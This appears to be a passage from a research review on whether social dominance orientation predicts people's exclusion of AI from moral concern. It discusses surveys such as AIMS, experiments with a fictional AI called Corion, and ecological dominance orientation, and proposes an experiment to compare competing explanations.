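Direct tests are still scarce. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, from December 2025, describes empirical research on the moral consideration of AI as "relatively sparse". In 2026, Ladak and colleagues published an article in *Computers in Human Behavior* on measuring substratism. That article is not covered here, so the 2022 survey may not be the only test.

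The closest behavioural parallel is a dictator game run by Weiß and colleagues, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money and the other has no say. Participants could offer 0 to 5 euros to each of four kinds of recipient: a person of lower, equal or higher status, and an AI. For a student, for example, the human recipients were a school leaver, another student and a doctoral student. Participants gave the AI an average of 1.32 euros, compared with 3.58 to 4.16 euros for the humans.

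| Recipient | Average offer (euros) | Correlation between SDO and offer |
|---|---|---|
| Person of equal status | 4.16 | −.40 |
| Person of higher status | 3.58 | −.32 |
| Person of lower status | 3.69 | −.28 |
| AI | 1.32 | −.13 |

People higher in SDO offered less to humans, but not reliably less to the AI, which resembles the survey result. However, Weiß and colleagues found that the effect of SDO did not differ significantly between human and artificial recipients, and concluded that people higher in SDO made lower offers in general. In a narrower comparison, the correlation between SDO and offers did differ between the AI and people of equal status (p = .018).

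Because the study had only 95 participants (91% of them women), the true correlation for the AI could be anywhere from about −.32 to .07. A low offer to an AI is also hard to interpret, because a person might care about how artificial beings are treated and still see no point in giving money to a program that cannot spend it.

Leshner studied whether people would want a robot as a friend or a sexual partner. Undergraduates imagined winning a robot friend that looked and behaved like a human, and then being offered a sex robot. Leshner expected students with high SDO to be more interested in both, reasoning that people who favour hierarchy might enjoy having a subordinate.

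People higher in SDO were more interested in sex with a robot (r = .24, and β = .21 with gender held constant). They were slightly less interested in friendship with one (r = −.14), but this association was no longer significant with gender held constant (β = −.13, p = .064). SDO also correlated strongly with hostile sexism (.57), which Leshner measured in the same survey. The published correlations imply that, with hostile sexism held constant, SDO's association with interest in sex falls to about .17 and its association with interest in friendship almost disappears (−.03).

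Wanting a sex robot or a robot friend is not a measure of moral concern. Someone may want a sex robot because they think it has no interests to consider, and someone who declines a robot friend may still object to cruelty towards robots. If high scorers see robots as things to use, that would be compatible with excluding robots from moral concern, but Leshner did not ask whether robots deserve fairness or protection.

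Román Almánzar and colleagues were concerned with people harmed by AI, not with harm to AI. They randomly assigned programmers in the United States to read a text that described correcting bias in AI either as part of a programmer's responsibility or as a job for others. The programmers then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they intended to correct bias against groups such as women, Black people and people with disabilities.

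| Opposition to equality | Text denying responsibility | Text assigning responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3.71 | 5.02 |
| Low | 5.61 | 5.70 |

Programmers who were more opposed to equality had weaker intentions to correct bias, especially after reading that it was not their job. Reading this made almost no difference to programmers who were less opposed. Opposition to equality, as Román Almánzar and colleagues measured it, therefore predicted a moral attitude in a setting that involved AI, but those at risk were human groups of the kind the SDO questionnaire was designed for.

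In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026) surveyed 472 adults in Serbia about their general opinions of AI, which are distinct from moral concern for it. Women with higher SDO had more positive attitudes to AI (β = .16). The estimate for men was similar but just missed significance (β = .17, p = .056). Men with higher SDO were more worried that ChatGPT impairs thinking (β = .22), while women with higher SDO were less worried (β = −.11).

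These estimates are fragile, partly because the three SDO items had an internal consistency of only .36, which would shrink any true correlation by about 40% even if the researchers measured everything else perfectly. Jovančević and colleagues also did not test whether the results for men and women differed significantly. Thinking that a chatbot is useful or dangerous is different from thinking that it can be wronged. In their introduction, Jovančević and colleagues cite Pauketat and Anthis to support the claim that SDO partly explains people's opinions of AI, but SDO explained almost nothing in the three analyses that Pauketat and Anthis reported in full.

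## Why might a preference for hierarchy matter for animals but not for AI?

At least three explanations are possible, and more than one could be true. A bias against artificial beings may have little to do with wanting some groups to stand above others. Most people may exclude AI because they think it feels nothing, whatever their views on hierarchy. Or the SDO questionnaire, which covers human groups, may be the wrong measure, and one of support for human dominance over nature might work better. Researchers have tested parts of each explanation, but the studies below did not test whether any of them accounts for SDO's weak result.

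### A separate bias against artificial beings

Pauketat and Anthis suggested that substratism may be psychologically separate from the wish for group hierarchy. The best support is their own survey, in which SDO was only weakly related to substratism, while substratism strongly predicted exclusion. Someone can want equal standing for all human groups and still regard every machine as a thing. A committed egalitarian who believes that people deserve equality because they are human might even have a reason to do so.

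National surveys suggest that many people want to keep machines in a lower position. The Sentience Institute surveys census-matched samples of US adults about their views of AI, particularly AI that could have feelings. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reported the first wave, which covered 1,232 people in late 2021. Most agreed that "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans". Since people usually score low on SDO, many of those who agreed would presumably reject a similar arrangement between human groups.

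In the same survey, about 48% of respondents with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle. Support was significantly higher for animals and for the environment. Few people think a river or forest has feelings, so a lack of feeling is unlikely to be the only reason AI received less support. However, people also depend on the environment, and some respondents may have doubted that a machine could ever be sentient.

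In the same survey, however, people who showed more concern for animals and the environment also tended to show more for AI, and vegans showed more concern for AI than meat eaters did. Some of the same influences may therefore shape concern for both animals and AI.

That influence need not be SDO, because an association weakens when it is indirect. Suppose SDO correlates at −.25 with concern for animals, and concern for animals correlates at .30 with concern for AI. If this were the only connection between SDO and concern for AI, their correlation would be −.25 × .30, or about −.08. A correlation that small would usually go undetected in a survey of 283 people.

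AI might also differ from animals because people see it as a threat. Duckitt and Sibley's theory links prejudice against threatening groups to authoritarianism rather than SDO. Respondents to the 2021 AIMS survey saw AI as a threat to Americans and to future generations, so authoritarianism might predict the exclusion of AI better than SDO does. But perceived threat hardly predicted exclusion in Pauketat and Anthis's survey, which gives this explanation little support.

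If the two biases are separate, SDO should remain a poor predictor even among people who fully accept that an AI can feel. Researchers could test this by describing two beings with the same thoughts and feelings, one biological and one artificial, and asking how wrong it would be to harm each. The difference between the two ratings would measure substratism without using questions that resemble the outcome, and SDO should hardly predict its size. The weak correlation between SDO and substratism has been observed, but it is still conjecture that they have separate psychological origins.

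### The belief that AI feels nothing

Most people accept that dogs and pigs feel pain, so they have to decide how much that pain counts, and a preference for hierarchy can influence that decision. Many people may never reach that decision about AI, because someone who thinks a chatbot feels nothing has no pain to weigh and can ignore its welfare without any wish to dominate it.

A minority of US adults think sentient AI already exists. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reported the AIMS wave of late 2024. In a national sample of 1,099 US adults, 17% thought sentient AI already existed, 45% thought it did not and 38% were unsure. Among 1,510 people from Prolific, the website that supplied participants for the 2022 test of SDO, 11% thought it existed and 64% thought it did not. Prolific users also showed less moral concern for AI, even after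 controls for demographic differences.

A real effect of SDO could be hard to detect because few people think AI can feel. Suppose SDO correlates at −.30 with concern for AI among the 17% who do, and at zero among everyone else. If both groups vary equally in SDO and in concern, the correlation in the whole sample will be no stronger than .17 × −.30, or about −.05. An association of that size falls well within the confidence intervals in Pauketat and Anthis's survey.

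However, people's ratings of AI in that survey varied widely, and science fiction fans were much less inclined to exclude it. The explanation works only if these differences came mainly from how much mind people saw in AI, or from other factors that have little to do with SDO.

#### Perceived mind and expectations of the future

A study of forecasts supports the idea that perceived mind matters more than ideology. In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) combined the 2021 and 2023 AIMS waves, which included 2,401 people in total. Respondents imagined a future in which sentient AI was widespread and rated six statements about it from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). They also rated how much current AI can think and feel. The regressions controlled for demographics, experience with AI and several other attitudes.

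| Forecast about sentient AI | Average rating | β for perceived mind | β for conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use it as a research subject | 3.43 | .21 | −.06 |
| People exploit its labour | 3.25 | .15 | −.07 |
| It is important to reduce the share that is unhappy | 3.05 | .20 | −.11 |
| Its welfare is an important social issue | 2.94 | .20 | −.09 |
| Advocacy for its rights is necessary | 2.93 | .18 | −.11 |
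| People treat it cruelly | 2.79 | .14 | −.07 |

Perceived mind and politics both predicted all six forecasts, but perceived mind was the stronger predictor each time. The two were almost unrelated (r = −.05), so conservatives saw about as much mind in AI as liberals did. If SDO follows the same pattern as conservatism, it would also be only weakly related to these attitudes.

That inference is indirect, because Pauketat and colleagues did not include SDO, and conservatism is only a rough substitute for it. Forecasts also differ from moral concern, since someone can expect cruelty towards AI without approving of it. People who saw more mind in AI expected both more cruelty towards it and more attention to its welfare.

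#### Experiments on what raises concern

Surveys cannot show whether perceiving a mind causes concern, but experiments can test this by varying the AI that people read about. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024), 1,163 US adults compared 13 pairs of imaginary AIs and said which AI in each pair would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions varied in seven features, drawn from a list of 11.

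Participants were 23.7 percentage points more likely to choose an AI that acted on moral judgments "to a great extent" than one that did not do so at all. The increase was 22.1 points for expressing emotions, 18.4 for recognising them and 17.6 for cooperating with humans, but only 10.6 for autonomy. A human-like body added 15.9 points compared with no body.

Every AI in the experiment was artificial, so a uniform bias against artificial beings could not explain these differences. The results fit the idea that signs of feeling matter, but good behaviour towards people mattered about as much. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as threatening and grant it concern only if it shows good intentions. Participants had to pick one AI even if they cared about neither, so their choices show only which one they cared about more.

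*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (December 2025) separates feeling from independence more carefully. In four preregistered experiments, 2,702 US adults read about a fictional AI assistant called Corion. One experiment varied whether Corion was autonomous, another whether it was sentient, and the last two combined both descriptions. For example, the sentient Corion felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze entered the room, while the autonomous one switched itself on and chose its own goals. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

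In the experiment that varied only sentience, the description raised participants' ratings of Corion's mind by about 45 points out of 100, but agreement that considerations of fairness apply to robots and AIs rose by only about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The final experiment, with 1,451 people, produced a similar contrast. The table gives the share of variance that each description explained, excluding variance due to the other.

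| Outcome | Sentience | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind | 49% | 11% |
| Support for treating AI well | 2% | 2% |
| Agreement that fairness applies to AI | 2% | 1% |
| Perceived harm from AI | 0.1% (not significant) | 0.3% |

Moral consideration was lowest when Corion was neither sentient nor autonomous. Giving it both qualities did not reliably raise consideration above the level for either one alone.

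These experiments show that describing an AI as sentient increases moral consideration, but the increase is small compared with the change in perceived mind. One likely reason is that the moral questions were about robots and AIs in general, so a participant could come to believe that Corion suffers without changing their opinion of other machines. The analysis did not include SDO, so the experiments do not show whether it matters more once people accept that an AI can feel.

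#### When sentience is taken for granted

Many AIMS questions specify that the AI is sentient. In 2023, 71% of US adults agreed that sentient AI deserves to be treated with respect, but only 38% supported legal rights for it. Doubts about whether current AI can feel do not explain this gap, since both questions concerned sentient AI. People disagree about what a sentient AI is owed, and SDO could influence that disagreement.

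The main AIMS surveys cannot show whether a preference for hierarchy matters for AI. The 2021 questionnaire had no SDO scale, and Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, used the same method with one minor wording change. The report on the 2024 wave refers to those two surveys for its methods and gives no results for SDO. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions another wave in 2025 but does not list its questions or results.

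SDO also appears to matter for things most people think have no feelings. *On the relation between social dominance orientation and environmentalism* (2018) covers 25 countries, with a student sample of 4,163, and reports that people higher in SDO were less environmentalist. If SDO can reduce concern for forests and rivers, AI's perceived lack of feeling should not by itself make SDO irrelevant. The comparison is imperfect because environmental damage also hurts people and animals.

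If the explanation is right, SDO should predict concern for AI more strongly among people who believe the AI is sentient. Pauketat and Anthis measured both SDO and expectations of future AI minds, so reanalyzing their data could provide a first test, although their sample of 283 people is too small to detect a modest difference. Experiments support the claim that perceived sentience affects concern, but the prediction about SDO is untested.

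### A questionnaire about the wrong hierarchy

SDO may also be a poor match for the attitude researchers want to predict. The SDO scale's statements concern groups of people, whereas excluding AI involves ranking humans above something nonhuman. Uenal, Sidanius and van der Linden (2022) used social dominance theory to develop a measure of Ecological Dominance Orientation (EDO), a person's preference for a hierarchy with humans above other animals and the natural environment.

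The EDO scale has only one item. Participants set a slider between 1 (less hierarchical) and 7 (more hierarchical) to show which relationship between humans and the environment they prefer (Kıral Uçar, Kaynak Malatyalı and Kaynak, 2025, *Social and Ecological Dominance Orientations, Climate Change Denial, and Pro-Environmental Behaviour*). The pictures at either end contrast an arrangement centred on humans with one centred on nature as a whole.

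EDO and SDO overlap but are clearly different. Kıral Uçar and colleagues surveyed 348 Turkish university students and found that the two correlated at .31, which means they shared about 10% of their variance. SDO overlaps about as much with human supremacy beliefs. Someone can therefore reject hierarchy among people and still want humans to rule over nature.

Research on animals gives the best reason to expect EDO to predict the exclusion of AI from moral concern, even though SDO did not. In five preregistered studies with 2,407 people in two countries, EDO was associated with speciesism even after its developers controlled for established measures of ideology. In two studies with 715 people in the United States and Germany, Uenal and colleagues found that SDO and EDO were independently associated with lower support for measures to limit climate change, which also suggests that EDO captures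 something SDO does not.

The Turkish results are less favourable, because EDO, which is about nature, did not predict environmental attitudes better than SDO, which is about people. Kıral Uçar and colleagues examined six forms of climate change denial, including rejecting the science, avoiding the subject and refusing to feel guilty. With age and gender controlled and both measures in the analysis, SDO predicted all six, while EDO predicted only the denial of guilt. SDO also correlated with less environmentally friendly behaviour (−.22), whereas EDO did not (−.07). EDO may have been at a disadvantage because it was measured with a single item, which usually contains more random error than a 16-item questionnaire like the one used for SDO.

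The wording of the SDO scale doesn't fully explain the difference either. *The influence of social dominance orientation and right-wing authoritarianism on environmentalism* notes that Pratto and colleagues found in 1994 that people higher in SDO gave somewhat less support to environmental policies. The 25-country study and the research on speciesism have similar results. If responses to statements about human groups can predict attitudes to animals and the environment, they could in principle predict attitudes to robots.

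High scorers may care about nature partly because of what it means for human groups. Kıral Uçar and colleagues cite research in which SDO was more closely linked to environmental attitudes in countries with greater inequality between groups. Attitudes to nature may therefore be shaped by the same motive that Dhont and colleagues considered for animals, which is defending a hierarchy among people. That motive would give high scorers less reason to exclude AI.

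EDO may have the same problem as SDO when applied to AI, because it covers animals and the natural environment but not machines. A person who wants humans to live as equals with wolves and forests may see AI as part of the industrial world that threatens them. Researchers might need to add an artificial being to the pictures used to measure EDO.

The AIMS statement about subservience comes closer to measuring a wish to rule over AI, as does the survey's statement that humans have the right to use artificial beings however they want. But both are so close to moral exclusion that a strong correlation with it would be little help in explaining what causes the exclusion.

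If the mismatch explains SDO's weak result, EDO should predict excluding AI better than SDO does, and a version of EDO that includes machines should predict it better still. Researchers have tested EDO's links with speciesism and climate attitudes, but its link with concern for AI is conjecture.

### How one experiment could compare the explanations

Researchers could measure SDO and EDO first, then randomly assign participants to read about an AI that feels or one that does not. The moral questions would have to concern that particular AI and not AI in general. Each explanation, taken alone, predicts different correlations with moral concern:

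| Explanation | SDO, AI without feelings | SDO, sentient AI | EDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against artificial beings is separate | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| People think AI feels nothing | Near zero | Negative | Negative only for the sentient AI |
| SDO asks about the wrong hierarchy | Near zero | Near zero | Negative for both |

Such an experiment is feasible. Participants rated Corion's capacity to feel at 69 out of 100 on average when it was described as sentient, compared with 6 when it was described as not sentient. Most were evidently willing to accept the description for the purposes of the study.

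If SDO correlates at −.30 with concern for a sentient AI and at zero with concern for an unfeeling one, about 170 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the first correlation is −.20 instead, each group would need about 385 people. The final Corion experiment had more than 700 people in each of its two sentience conditions, so a study of that size with a short SDO scale added would be large enough.
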